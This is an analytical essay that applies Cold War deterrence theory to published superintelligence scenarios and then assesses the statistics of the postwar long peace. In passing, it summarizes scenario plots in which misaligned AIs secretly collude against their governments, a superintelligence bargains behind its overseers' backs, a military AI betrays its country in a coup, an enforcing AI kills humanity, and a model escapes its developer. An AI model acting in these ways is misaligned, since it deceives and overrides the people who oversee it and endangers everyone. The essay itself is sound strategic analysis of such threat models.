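# Offense, Defense and Deterrence Among Several Superintelligence-Armed Powers: How to Judge Whether Such a World Would Be Stable

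## What makes a world of several armed powers stable

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Many published scenarios of the years after its arrival describe a multipolar world, in which several powers have advanced AI and none can dictate to the rest. Such a world lasts only if every power continues to judge peace a better choice than attack, even when relations are bad. American strategists studied this problem for nuclear weapons in the late 1950s, and most of the terms for judging these scenarios come from their work.

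Nuclear weapons also matter directly, since the United States and China lead in AI and both have nuclear arsenals. Sam Winter-Levy, who works on AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that nuclear deterrence is a key check on technologically superior states. While deterrence holds, an AI leader may still have to temper its demands on a nuclear-armed rival, even after becoming far richer and stronger. If AI undermines deterrence, the leader could threaten and dominate that rival.

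### First strikes, second strikes and deterrence

A first strike is the attack that opens a nuclear war, and a second strike is the victim's retaliation. A counterforce strike targets the enemy's weapons and command systems, which an attacker would do in the hope of escaping retaliation. A second-strike force consists of weapons that can survive a first strike and still inflict unacceptable harm. Winter-Levy's co-author Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told 80,000 Hours that a state could defeat such a force by destroying the whole arsenal at once, by disabling the networks that carry the order to retaliate, or by building missile defenses strong enough to make retaliation an empty threat.

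Deterrence means persuading a rival not to attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable harm in return, such as a missile strike on the rival's capital. Deterrence by denial makes the attack likely to fail, for example by fortifying a border. The standard reference for the distinction is Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019), a later formal model, treats denial as raising the chance of stopping the aggressor's forces and punishment as raising the aggressor's costs. The two overlap in nuclear strategy, because hiding a missile submarine prevents a successful counterforce strike and also preserves the submarine for retaliation.

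### The security dilemma

No world government protects states from one another, so each arms for its own safety, which often makes others less safe. The best-known analysis of this problem is Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size threatened every country with a coast, colonies or sea trade, whatever the British intended. Two states that both want only to keep what they have can therefore end up arming against each other.

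According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether a rival can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and on the offense-defense balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed compared with how much a defender must spend to stop the attack. (This balance is hard enough to measure that it needs a separate check.) If defense is cheaper than offense and looks different from it, a state can make itself safe without alarming anyone.

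A false belief that attackers have the advantage can be as dangerous as a real advantage. Most European leaders in 1914 expected a short, easy war in which the army that moved first would disrupt the other's mobilization, so once war seemed likely they felt strong pressure to move. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave defenders the advantage. At sea, the same governments knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts protected fleets in harbor, and each navy began the war by preparing to defend itself. The political quarrel was the same on land and at sea, so the comparison is unusually clean evidence that the expected advantage of attacking itself affects whether states prepare to attack or defend.

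### Why owning the bomb is not enough

In the late 1950s, many Western commentators thought that two nuclear powers would deter each other more or less automatically. The journalist Richard Rovere wrote that even if the Soviet Union had ten thousand missiles with warheads and the United States had only ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, attacking would still be insane. Wohlstetter (1958), in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, replied that the ten bombs would probably never leave the ground. Even if each bomber were at a separate base, in a shelter that could withstand anything short of being inside the bomb crater, he put the chance of one surviving at around one in a million.

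On this argument, deterrence depends on the ability to strike second, which peacetime weapon counts do not measure. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive a decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, penetrate the defenses, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. A force that cannot clear all six is useless. Losses also multiply across the hurdles. If four-fifths of the weapons get past each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third of the original force destroys its targets.

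He also warned that uncertainty about an attack deters the attacker only if the attacker is the one who is uncertain. The defender's uncertainty is not enough, because the attacker knows its own weapons better and chooses when to strike. The same applies to AI scenarios. An outside analyst who cannot tell whether AI will make it possible to find submarines has not shown that an attacker would hold back.

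Wohlstetter's timetable was too pessimistic. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) reports that the Soviet Union still had only a limited long-range nuclear force in 1962. But later theorists kept Wohlstetter's argument about survival, which does not depend on the timetable.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling asked whether mutual fear could push two rational powers into a war that neither wanted. He gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. The analysis became a chapter of Schelling's book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

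His answer is less simple than the story suggests. In one example from the book, each side values peace at 1, a successful surprise attack at 0.5, simultaneous attack at 0, and suffering a surprise attack at −0.5. Each side also has a known chance of attacking for no good reason, through madness or a mistake. If that chance is 20 percent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If it is 80 percent, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack. The threshold is 50 percent, and both sides attack if either side's chance is above it. Below the threshold, one side's fear of attack doesn't increase the other's, so players who calculate don't spiral gradually toward war.

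The spiral returns when governments rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that wants to miss fewer real attacks has to act on weaker evidence and accept more false alarms. This raises the risk of an accidental attack on its rival, which will usually respond by acting on weaker evidence too, so the danger grows even though both governments are behaving sensibly.

Schelling concluded that a nuclear balance is stable only when neither side can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. Oddly, this means that weapons able to hit only cities are reassuring, because they give their owner no reason to strike first. Weapons accurate enough to find and destroy missiles are more dangerous to the balance, since they give both sides a reason to strike before the other does.

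### Crisis stability, arms-race stability and luck

Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it expects war. Arms-race stability, as Acton defines it, exists when no state has, or thinks it has, a reason to expand or improve its nuclear force for fear that a rival would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. He regards the two as one problem on different timescales, since a state that fears for its forces can fire them within minutes, put them on alert within hours, move them within months or build more within years. This fear helped cause the Cuban Missile Crisis. Nikita Khrushchev learned early in 1962 that the United States had studied a first-strike plan the previous summer, and this helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba.

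Arms-race stability and crisis stability can also move in opposite directions. Schelling supposed that a country needs 100 surviving missiles to deter attack, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. An attacker then needs slightly more than 200 missiles to reduce a force of 200 to below 100, more than 800 to do the same to a force of 400, and more than 2,400 for a force of 800. So a build-up on both sides, which looks like arms-race instability, can leave each side less tempted to strike in a crisis. Readers therefore can't tell from growing arsenals alone whether the world in a scenario is becoming more or less stable.

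Neither condition is the same as peace. Rivals with vulnerable forces may avoid war for decades because no crisis was severe enough, or because a false alarm came when tensions were low. In 1969 the Chinese defense minister put his country's nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet attack. In 1978 the United States dispersed bombers after two Soviet missile submarines came close to its east coast. Neither incident led to war, but that alone cannot show whether the forces were stable or the countries were lucky.

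### The first-strike test

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, turned these ideas into a comparison between striking and waiting. A simplified version of the test in Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, counts continued peace as zero. Striking first then pays when

sG − (1 − s)L > −qH

Here s is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, G the gain if it does, and L the loss from retaliation if it does not. On the right, q is the chance that the rival strikes first if one waits, and H the loss if that happens. Solving for s gives the success rate an attacker needs:

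s > (L − qH) / (G + L)

Suppose G = 1 and L = H = 100, so that nuclear devastation is a hundred times as bad as victory is good. An attacker that sees no chance of its rival striking (q = 0) needs s above 100/101, or about 0.99. If it sees a 20 percent chance (q = 0.2), it needs s above only 80/101, or about 0.79. Fear of being struck lowers the threshold even though the weapons and the value of victory are unchanged.

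| Chance that the rival strikes first (q) | Success rate needed, G = 1 and L = H = 100 | Same, with the prize ten times larger (G = 10) | Same as the first case, with retaliation half as bad (L = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0 |

The last column shows the effect of halving the retaliation, since a damaged force will often retaliate less heavily than an intact one would attack. If the state does not fear an attack, halving the retaliation hardly changes the required success rate. At even odds of an attack, the required rate falls to zero, because the state expects to lose 50 whether it waits or launches a strike with no hope of success.

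Ellsberg also asked how likely an enemy attack must seem before striking looks better than waiting, and he called that probability the critical risk. With the same G, L and H, the critical risk is about q = 0.09 for a state with a 90 percent chance of disarming its rival and about 0.90 for a state with a 10 percent chance. He therefore advised states to protect their retaliatory forces in ways that add little to their ability to strike first. The American plan to put exposed, slow-reacting missiles in Europe did the opposite. Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them without warning, so they added little to America's ability to retaliate, but they made an American first strike more effective. That lowered the Soviet critical risk and could also lead Soviet leaders to think an American strike was more likely.

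Setting the value of peace at zero is often too generous. Wohlstetter saw deterrence as a matter of comparative risks, and a government facing defeat in a regional war or revolt at home might find a surprise attack less risky than waiting. If waiting brings a certain loss of 20, the probability of success needed to justify striking first falls to 0.79, even if the government has no fear of a nuclear attack by its rival.

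The values of G, L and H are guesses, and a real strike rarely ends in complete success or complete failure. The test is therefore better for judging whether a change makes striking first more or less attractive than for predicting war. Acton warns that technical first-strike stability is necessary for crisis stability but not sufficient, because panic, bad advice and misperception also matter. He thinks a frightened state is more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down than to attempt a disarming strike. The test also has to be run for each side, because anything that raises one power's s gives its rival a reason to raise its q.

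### What a stable scenario needs

A scenario in which several powers live side by side for long has to meet six conditions.

1. Forces survive. After the worst attack that its rivals could mount, each power still has enough weapons to inflict unacceptable harm.
2. Retaliation gets through. Somebody can still give the order, the order reaches the weapons, and enough of them penetrate the rival's defenses.
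3. Rivals believe the threat. They also have to believe that restraint will keep them safe, since, as Schelling observed, a threat of destruction deters only with an implied promise not to carry it out against a rival that complies.
4. No power expects to lose its deterrent soon. One that does has a motive for preventive war, a war started now because the attacker expects to be weaker later.
5. The victim can identify the attacker. Otherwise the threat of punishment has no clear target, and a third party could provoke two others into war with an attack that either might blame on the other.
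6. Decisions stay under control. Even a calm and orderly government is an imperfect decision system in a crisis, Schelling wrote, and its choice may depend on who happens to be in the room.

The following sections first examine what a scenario assumes and how much the peace since 1945 can prove, then give checks for these conditions in roughly the order above.

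## Finding what a scenario assumes about deterrence

Most published scenarios of a world with superintelligence are stories, with their military assumptions scattered through the plot, footnotes and side boxes. Testing a scenario against the six conditions above requires finding these assumptions first. A reader can find most of them by asking five questions.

1. Who could strike whom, and with what? An answer names weapons and targets. "A large military advantage" is not an answer.
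2. What would survive? The answer has to cover the weapons, the people who can order retaliation, and the links between them.
3. Why does nobody strike during the transition, the period when one power is pulling ahead and its rivals can still do something about it?
4. If the powers sign a treaty, why does each of them keep it?
5. Do the authors model these answers, argue for them or only assert them? A model has stated rules or numbers that could have produced a different result. An argument gives reasons. In an assertion, the thing simply happens in the plot.

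A quick way to begin is to search the scenario for "nuclear", "missile", "submarine" and "first strike". The passages around each hit still need reading, because a character may raise a question that the plot never settles.

### The scenarios

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, whose members include the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* describes a race between two fictional companies, OpenBrain in America and DeepCent in China, and has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend. America and China arm, their AIs broker a treaty in 2029, and the AI that enforces it kills humanity in 2030. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain returns to a safer design. Its superintelligence makes a secret bargain with China's misaligned AI in July 2028, and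 around 2030 the AIs on both sides help overthrow the Chinese government.

Neither ending describes a lasting multipolar world, and the AI Futures Project does not expect one. It predicts that the race will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender", because the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage.

The AI Futures Project calls its later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without the agreement, it would have arrived in 2030.

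*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios written for the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. "Arms Race" is the most relevant to deterrence, and has one ending called "Hot War" and another called "Multipolar World". In another scenario, the two countries restrict AI after a model escapes from its developer. In "The Plateau", AI progress stalls. The remaining two are mainly about the power of a few companies and about AI that improves itself.

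RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues, sets out eight futures with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. RAND's newsletter announcing the report, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), describes "Cold War 2" as a future in which decentralized AGI development could empower America's rivals, especially China. In "The New '90s", centralized development empowers the United States instead. These descriptions cover who gains from AGI, which is only a starting point for working out who could attack whom.

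### Who could strike, and with what

*AI 2027* is the most specific about weapons. In August 2027 the White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese data centers. By 2029, in the race ending, both countries have insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers, interceptors against long-range missiles, and new missiles that are harder to intercept. A footnote suggests that a few thousand undersea drones might be able to find and follow enemy nuclear submarines, then attack them all at once to prevent retaliation. That possibility matters more for nuclear deterrence than any of these weapons.

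"Arms Race", by Özcan and colleagues, starts with attacks on electricity. An American cyberattack in February 2028 cuts much of the power to China's main AI project and delays it by a month. China attacks the grids near American data centers, but gas-powered backup generators limit the damage. The scenario specifies a weapon, a target and a result for both attacks, so a reader can at least ask whether they are realistic.

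Other scenarios make the two sides equal without explaining how they became so. This is stipulated parity, and it usually shows in words such as "balance", "deadlock" or "equilibrium". The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* has a "cyberwarfare deadlock" in December 2027, but the AI Futures Project gives reasons for it. Both companies have adopted extreme security, and DeepCent works entirely from one protected zone. American attacks and the precautions against them still slow DeepCent by about 25 percent, rising to 40 percent by February, so the deadlock lasts about two months. In "Multipolar World", a "three-way balance of power" begins to emerge in 2029, after the United States and China let the European Union develop advanced AI so that it can monitor them. But Özcan and colleagues never compare what the three could do to one another in a war.

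A scenario can also assume parity through its definitions. Suppose an author calls an outcome multipolar only if no state ever gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to defeat or coerce all rivals without unacceptable losses. Every multipolar outcome then lacks such a lead by definition, but the reader still doesn't know what prevented one.

Equal AI would not guarantee stability. If America and China both built the undersea drones and the drones worked, each could destroy the other's submarines, and each would have a reason to strike first. By Ellsberg's test, if a state can probably disarm its rival, even a small fear of attack makes striking look better than waiting, and this would be true of both countries.

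### What would survive

American officials in *AI 2027* ask the right question in August 2027: "What if AI undermines nuclear deterrence?" Nobody in the story answers it. The undersea drones remain an idea on a list, and the scenario does not say whether either country builds them or whether they work.

Nuclear weapons affect the slowdown ending only briefly. In February 2028 OpenBrain's AI warns the President that a race for dominance could provoke a war, possibly a nuclear one, and that China is already making vague threats. He chooses the race because, as the AI Futures Project describes the thinking, China may not fight, and if it does, "a deal can probably be made before it goes nuclear." China's nuclear weapons therefore fail to restrain him, and they play no further part in the plot. In July the two superintelligences divide outer space according to their relative power, without any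 mention of China's warheads, and around 2030 a bloodless coup removes the government that owns them.

Presumably nobody launches a missile because China has integrated its AI into its military, and that AI has agreed to betray the country. If so, the scenario assumes that a nuclear state can lose its deterrent because its own AI changes sides, even while all its submarines are safe at sea. This is a strong assumption about command, and the scenario leaves it unstated, although it would deserve more scrutiny than most of the weapons the scenario lists.

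"Arms Race" has the opposite problem. In 2028 China's leaders worry that superhuman AI will give the United States reliable missile defenses, or cyberattacks and drone swarms that could "neutralise nuclear arsenals before they are even launched". Soon afterwards, in "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan and says it does not rule out nuclear action unless the United States halts its secret AI work. The US President offers concessions because he won't risk catastrophe. The nuclear threat works as it might have in 1962, and the earlier doubts about whether China's arsenal would still be usable play no further part.

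This is the shortcut of carrying nuclear deterrence over unchanged. A reader can recognize it when a nuclear threat succeeds late in a scenario, even though earlier passages gave reasons to think the threat might be empty. Two explanations would fit the plot. American leaders may believe that China's arsenal would survive a first strike, in which case the same standoff could recur for years. Or they may believe that China is about to lose its deterrent and might use it while it still can. In the second case, China would have a motive for preventive war. Özcan and colleagues do not choose between the two explanations, so a reader cannot tell how stable their multipolar world is.

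It is reasonable to assume that deterrence will work as it does today if AI changes little. In "The Plateau", policymakers and defense analysts come to believe that AI will not provide a decisive military edge. If they are right, today's nuclear forces should deter about as well as they do now. RAND's "Cold War 2" calls for more care, because its title alone may lead readers to assume that deterrence will work as it did in the first Cold War. Readers should look for reasons why it would, starting with what happens to submarines and missile defenses once several powers have AGI.

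### Why nobody strikes during the transition

The weaker side has the most reason to attack when it sees its position weakening and can still do serious harm. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, that moment comes in November 2027. China's DeepCent is three months behind, and the country's leader understands that American AI could soon make regime change easy. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause, but Washington refuses.

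After December 2027 the story moves to the middle of 2028, when Chinese and American AIs are both promoting an arms build-up. The AI Futures Project explains that the AIs don't fight because they have reached a private understanding against the humans, but this doesn't explain why Chinese leaders waited through the preceding months. This shortcut skips the transition, and its easiest sign to spot is a jump in the dates soon after a frightened government has run out of peaceful options.

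The slowdown ending covers the problem at greater length. In December 2027, China is considering war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international regulator, but the two governments do nothing. The AI Futures Project gives political reasons for the failed talks, since neither side wants to be seen as giving in and neither trusts the available checks on cheating. It gives no comparable reason for China's restraint over the next seven months.

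Unlike the other stories, "Hot War" shows deterrence failing. China invades Taiwan, largely automated commands retaliate within seconds, and drones sink aircraft carriers. When China starts losing, it strikes several American data centers. The United States hits data centers on the Chinese mainland and warns that it will treat any further attack on its AI infrastructure as a nuclear first strike. Özcan and colleagues end the story there, without saying whether the warning works.

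A simple way to check a transition is to count the months between the point when a power has reason to fear defeat and the point when some new protection takes effect. If the chance of war is p in each month, the chance of at least one war over n months is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

In the slowdown ending, at least 10 months pass between China considering war in December 2027 and treaty-compliant chips becoming a majority, since they are still a minority in October 2028. In the race ending, about 14 months pass between China's rejected offer and the start of 2029, the year of the deal. In "Multipolar World", roughly 40 months pass between China's demand in July 2028 and the world finishing the installation of tamper-proof chips, which still needs about two more years at the end of 2029.

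| Ending | Months exposed | Chance of war at 0.5% a month | Chance of war at 2% a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | 10 or more | 5% or more | 18% or more |
| *AI 2027*, race | about 14 | 7% | 25% |
| "Arms Race", Multipolar World | about 40 | 18% | 55% |

The monthly rates are invented, as the source gives none, and a real crisis would not have the same risk every month. Even so, the table shows why a fragile truce that must last for years needs more explanation than one that must last until autumn.

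### Why each side keeps the treaty

A treaty ends the danger only if each side expects to do worse by breaking it. If a scenario moves from the signing to calmer times without explaining why each side would expect that, its author has assumed that the treaty keeps the peace.

In a side box of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project argues for the mechanism behind the deal between the two countries, though the story of the race ending says only that they "achieve diplomatic victory". The two superintelligences jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to carry out a compromise between them, and each country replaces its old AIs with it under inspection. In the slowdown ending, the replacement chips can run nothing else. If one country cheats when the swap is 30 percent complete, it has to fight the converted 30 percent of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's.

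The argument is strongest for equal powers. If each side has 100 units of power, a cheater at the 30 percent mark has 70 units left against 130. But in December 2027 of the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has five times as much computing power as DeepCent. Treating computing power as a rough stand-in for military power, give the United States 500 units and China 100. At 30 percent, an American cheater still has 350 units against 250, and the advantage does not disappear until 40 percent of its infrastructure has changed over. For a leader r times as strong as its rival, the break-even point is

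(r − 1) / 2r

The break-even point is 25 percent for a leader twice as strong and approaches 50 percent as the gap widens. The AI Futures Project partly anticipates the problem by noting that the countries could replace their most important chips first. But until the break-even point, something else has to restrain the leader, most obviously a Chinese nuclear force that could survive an attack. The treaty was supposed to replace that kind of deterrence, but may depend on it for the first several months.

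The mechanism also depends on solving alignment, the problem of making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. The authors say that building an AI bound to a treaty is impossible today but would become easy once someone solves alignment for superintelligence. In their race ending, where the AIs are misaligned, Consensus-1 settles the conflict between the two AIs and then wipes out the people who believed the treaty served them.

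Plan A gives both governments reasons to comply from the start. It calls for AI research to be published. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that countries have less reason to race for a secret advantage if nobody can hoard breakthroughs. All AI chips would go to data centers that both countries audit. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says new chips would be easy to control because only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them. The deal's main penalty is mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), in which each side can destroy the other's data centers if the other cheats. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains why MACD is central to the plan: if the deal broke down, AI might advance much faster than it would have without any deal.

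Critics question both the penalty and the rest of the agreement. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that exposed data centers can fill the role of survivable nuclear forces. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan covers the standoff over computing power in detail but includes no procedures for making decisions under the deal.

A reader should check nuclear forces separately in Plan A, because the ability to destroy a rival's data centers doesn't hide a submarine or get a missile past an interceptor. The plan also allows a great deal of change before 2040. By the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans are in paid work, according to the interview summary *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. An economy that automated could mass-produce new sensors and interceptors, so a reader should ask what the deal does about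 them.

The scenario about an escaped model contrasts two agreements. In early 2029 the American and Chinese presidents, using a new hotline, agree to restrict the public release of more capable models, but both countries keep developing them internally. In the ending "Unstable Pause", in 2031 America announces a year-long exception for government research, and China copies it within days. In "Licensed Utopia", the two countries sign a treaty that licenses AI companies, taxes them at 25 percent and shares the money among the members. The treaty gives governments a financial reason to stay in, but Özcan and colleagues do not say what the other members would do if America or China left. Nuclear forces do not appear in either ending.

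### What the authors model, argue and assert

| Scenario | Who could strike, and with what | What would survive | Why nobody strikes | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | Both countries, with cyberattacks, drones and missiles | Unclear; officials raise the question and nobody answers it | The AIs collude; China's earlier restraint goes unexplained | Treaty argued, transition asserted |
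| *AI 2027*, slowdown | Both, with America ahead; China hints at nuclear war | Unclear; China's arsenal drops out of the plot | America gambles that China won't fight, then the AIs bargain | Treaty argued, transition asserted |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Each can destroy the other's data centers | Data centers are vulnerable by design; nuclear forces need a separate check | Shared research, and loss of computing power for cheats | Argued |
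| "Arms Race", Hot War | Both, with cyberattacks, drones and missiles | Unclear; the story stops before a nuclear exchange | They do strike | Asserted |
| "Arms Race", Multipolar World | China makes a nuclear threat; cyberattacks continue | Enough for the threat to work, despite earlier doubts | Fear of catastrophe, then unreliable evidence of cheating | Asserted |
| Escaped model, both endings | Some American officials expect AI to be decisive over Taiwan | Not discussed | Limited agreements, later a treaty in one ending | Mostly asserted |
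| "The Plateau" | AI adds no decisive weapon | Today's forces, by implication | Little changes | Stated as a premise |
| RAND, "Cold War 2" | America's rivals gain, especially China | Not covered in RAND's summary | Not covered in RAND's summary | Not covered in RAND's summary |

Some of these gaps are defensible, because a scenario can be useful for raising a question its readers had not considered, even if it does not answer it. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents its five stories as "thought-provoking, diverse jumping-off points" for testing policies. Özcan and colleagues developed them through expert consultation and a systematic comparison of the main uncertainties, and did not set out to forecast a war. A policymaker who does not believe the truce in "Multipolar World" would last can still use the story to ask how inspectors would verify it.

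*AI 2027* can be read more strictly, since its stated goal is "predictive accuracy". Its authors drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out the decisions of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. They also admit that for events from October 2027 onward, they are guessing at the strategy of AIs more capable than the best humans in most fields, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player.

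Tabletop exercises are decent evidence about some of the assumptions, such as whether a player in China's position would ask for a pause and whether a player in America's position would turn it down. They cannot show whether drones would find a submarine, because the organizers have to decide that before the game or invent a rule for it. RAND also runs such exercises. Its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* reports hundreds of simulations of disruption caused by advanced AI but does not present them as the basis for the eight futures.

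Plan A comes with the fullest defense of a mechanism of deterrence. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, spent about 24 minutes of a long interview with 80,000 Hours on whether MACD would work, after separate discussions of enforcement and cheating. Plan A recommends the deal, so how likely governments are to adopt it is a separate question from whether it would hold once adopted, which is the question that matters for stability.

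Formal models are rarer. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) observes that the effect of AGI on competition between the United States and China has received "comparatively less rigorous attention". *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper, models the race as a series of games with stated moves and payoffs. When Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment, the players can have reasons to cooperate on preventing the spread of AGI. The payoffs are still judgments, but a reader who disagrees with one can change it and check whether the players would still cooperate.

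## How much the nuclear long peace can show

Applying nuclear deterrence to a world of superintelligence means relying on the long peace, the absence of direct war between the major powers from 1945 to December 2026, a span of 81 years. It is the only long record of how rivals with such destructive weapons behave. Its value as evidence depends on how likely war was in those years, and on whether whatever prevented it will still work once powers have superintelligence.

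### The rate of war that 81 quiet years support

Suppose the chance of a major-power war is the same every year, and call it r. The chance of 81 years without one is then (1 − r)⁸¹, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/81, or 3.7 percent a year. A higher rate would have made so long a peace less than 5 percent likely, so 3.7 percent is a 95 percent upper bound on r. Statisticians call this shortcut, dividing 3 by the number of years, the rule of three. The true rate could be far lower, so the bound is not an estimate of r, though people sometimes use it as one.

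For a single estimate, the usual choice is Laplace's rule of succession. After s wars in n years, it puts the chance of a war next year at

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

With no wars in 81 years, that is 1/83, or about 1.2 percent. At a steady 1.2 percent a year, the chance of at least one war in a century is roughly 70 percent. That figure is somewhat too high, because under the rule each further year of peace would lower the estimate. Allowing for this, the chance of a war within m years is m / (n + m + 1), which gives 55 percent for a century.

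Both figures depend partly on Laplace's starting assumption that every rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. Before any evidence, the rule puts the chance of war in the first year at one half, which is implausibly high. After 81 years the assumption matters much less, but it still raises the estimate.

American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea from 1950 to 1953. Some writers allow for this by counting from 1953, but that hardly changes the result because it excludes the war. Counting Korea as one war in 81 years doubles the Laplace estimate. The Soviet-Chinese border fighting of 1969 was much smaller, but a strict reader could count it too.

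| Way of counting | 95% upper bound per year | Laplace estimate per year | War within a century, fixed rate | Same, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war since 1945 | 3.7% | 1.2% | 70% | 55% |
| Clock restarted in 1953 | 4.1% | 1.3% | 74% | 57% |
| Korea counted as one war in 81 years | 5.9% | 2.4% | 91% | 80% |
| Korea and 1969 both counted | 7.8% | 3.6% | 97% | 91% |

For comparison, the Mershon Center's *An End to War?* summarizes work by the political scientist Bear Braumoeller, who found an average of two systemic wars (wars that engulf the leading powers) per century over the past five centuries, or a chance of about 2 percent a year. At that rate, the chance of 81 years without a systemic war is 19 percent. Braumoeller concluded that the world would need 150 years without one to establish a trend toward peace, which is about how long it takes for the chance to drop below 5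 percent.

A peace too short to pass that test is still evidence. Suppose someone in 1945 thought it equally likely that the annual chance of war was still 2 percent, the old rate, or had fallen to 0.2 percent. After 81 years of peace, that person should favor the lower rate by more than four to one. The chance of war over the next century would then be about 31 percent. Slightly more than half of that comes from the possibility that the rate did not fall in 1945.

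### The dispute over whether war has declined

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that violence of many kinds has declined over the centuries. His evidence on war came mainly from the decades since 1945.

His critics start from the sizes of wars, which roughly follow a power law, meaning that most wars are small and a few are enormous. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) cites figures from the standard database, Correlates of War, showing that the median war between states since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. When a few rare wars cause most of the deaths, long stretches without such a war are normal.

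Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, collected 565 conflicts from the years 1 to 2015 that each killed more than 3,000 people. Those that killed at least 5 million came 93 years apart on average, though the gaps varied enormously. If such wars arrive at random at that rate, the chance of going 81 years without one is about 42 percent. Many of the ancient death tolls are not much better than guesses, but the pattern held when they randomly dropped up to a tenth of the larger conflicts. They conclude that the data neither support nor refute a structural change, a weaker claim than the paper's reputation suggests.

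*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) restates a test that Clauset first published in 2018. He kept the starting dates of 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003 but gave each war a size drawn at random from the real sizes, so the simulated histories had no trend in severity. The real record has only five large wars (at least 26,625 battle deaths) between 1940 and 2003. In 62 percent of the simulations, some 64-year stretch was at least as quiet. Clauset then extended the postwar pattern into the future and found that it would have to last about 100 more years before it could be distinguished from chance. He gave the range as 100 to 140 years in Nautilus' *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*.

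Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead* (2019) covers both how often states use force and how many people die. Marginal Revolution's *Frequency of conflict initiation worldwide* (2019) quotes his finding that the median rate at which conflicts begin quadrupled between 1815 and the end of the Cold War, then dropped by more than half. He found no significant change in how deadly wars are once they start. According to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019), he estimates that if people keep fighting 50 wars a century, the chance of one that kills over 1 percent of humanity in battle is about 13 percent per century.

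The best reply to the critics uses better data. In *After the Hemoclysm*, Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel point out that Correlates of War includes a war from before the 1920s only if Britain or France recognized both sides as states. It therefore lists no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, which makes the nineteenth century look more peaceful than it was. They used a different database, Project Mars, which covers 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011. The rate up to 1950 was 1.34 wars a year, which predicts about 82 for 1951–2011. There were 49, and the probability of so few if the rate had not changed is below 1 in 10,000. There were 28 wars of above-median size against a prediction of about 40, a gap that chance would produce roughly 3 percent of the time. The evidence on the very largest wars is ambiguous.

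They also found that, for wars above the median size, a test of this kind has less than an even chance of detecting a real decline of 30 percent. So a finding of no significant change in large wars does not show that the risk stayed the same. Clauset accepts this and says only that any change cannot have been dramatic.

Other researchers have estimated the date of the change from the data. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, found breaks around 1910 and 1950, and less certain ones around the 1830s and 1994. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) also reports 1950 as the best estimate for wars between states. The 1910 and 1950 breaks, on either side of the world wars, fit a period of exceptional violence followed by a return to normal about as well as they fit a new peace.

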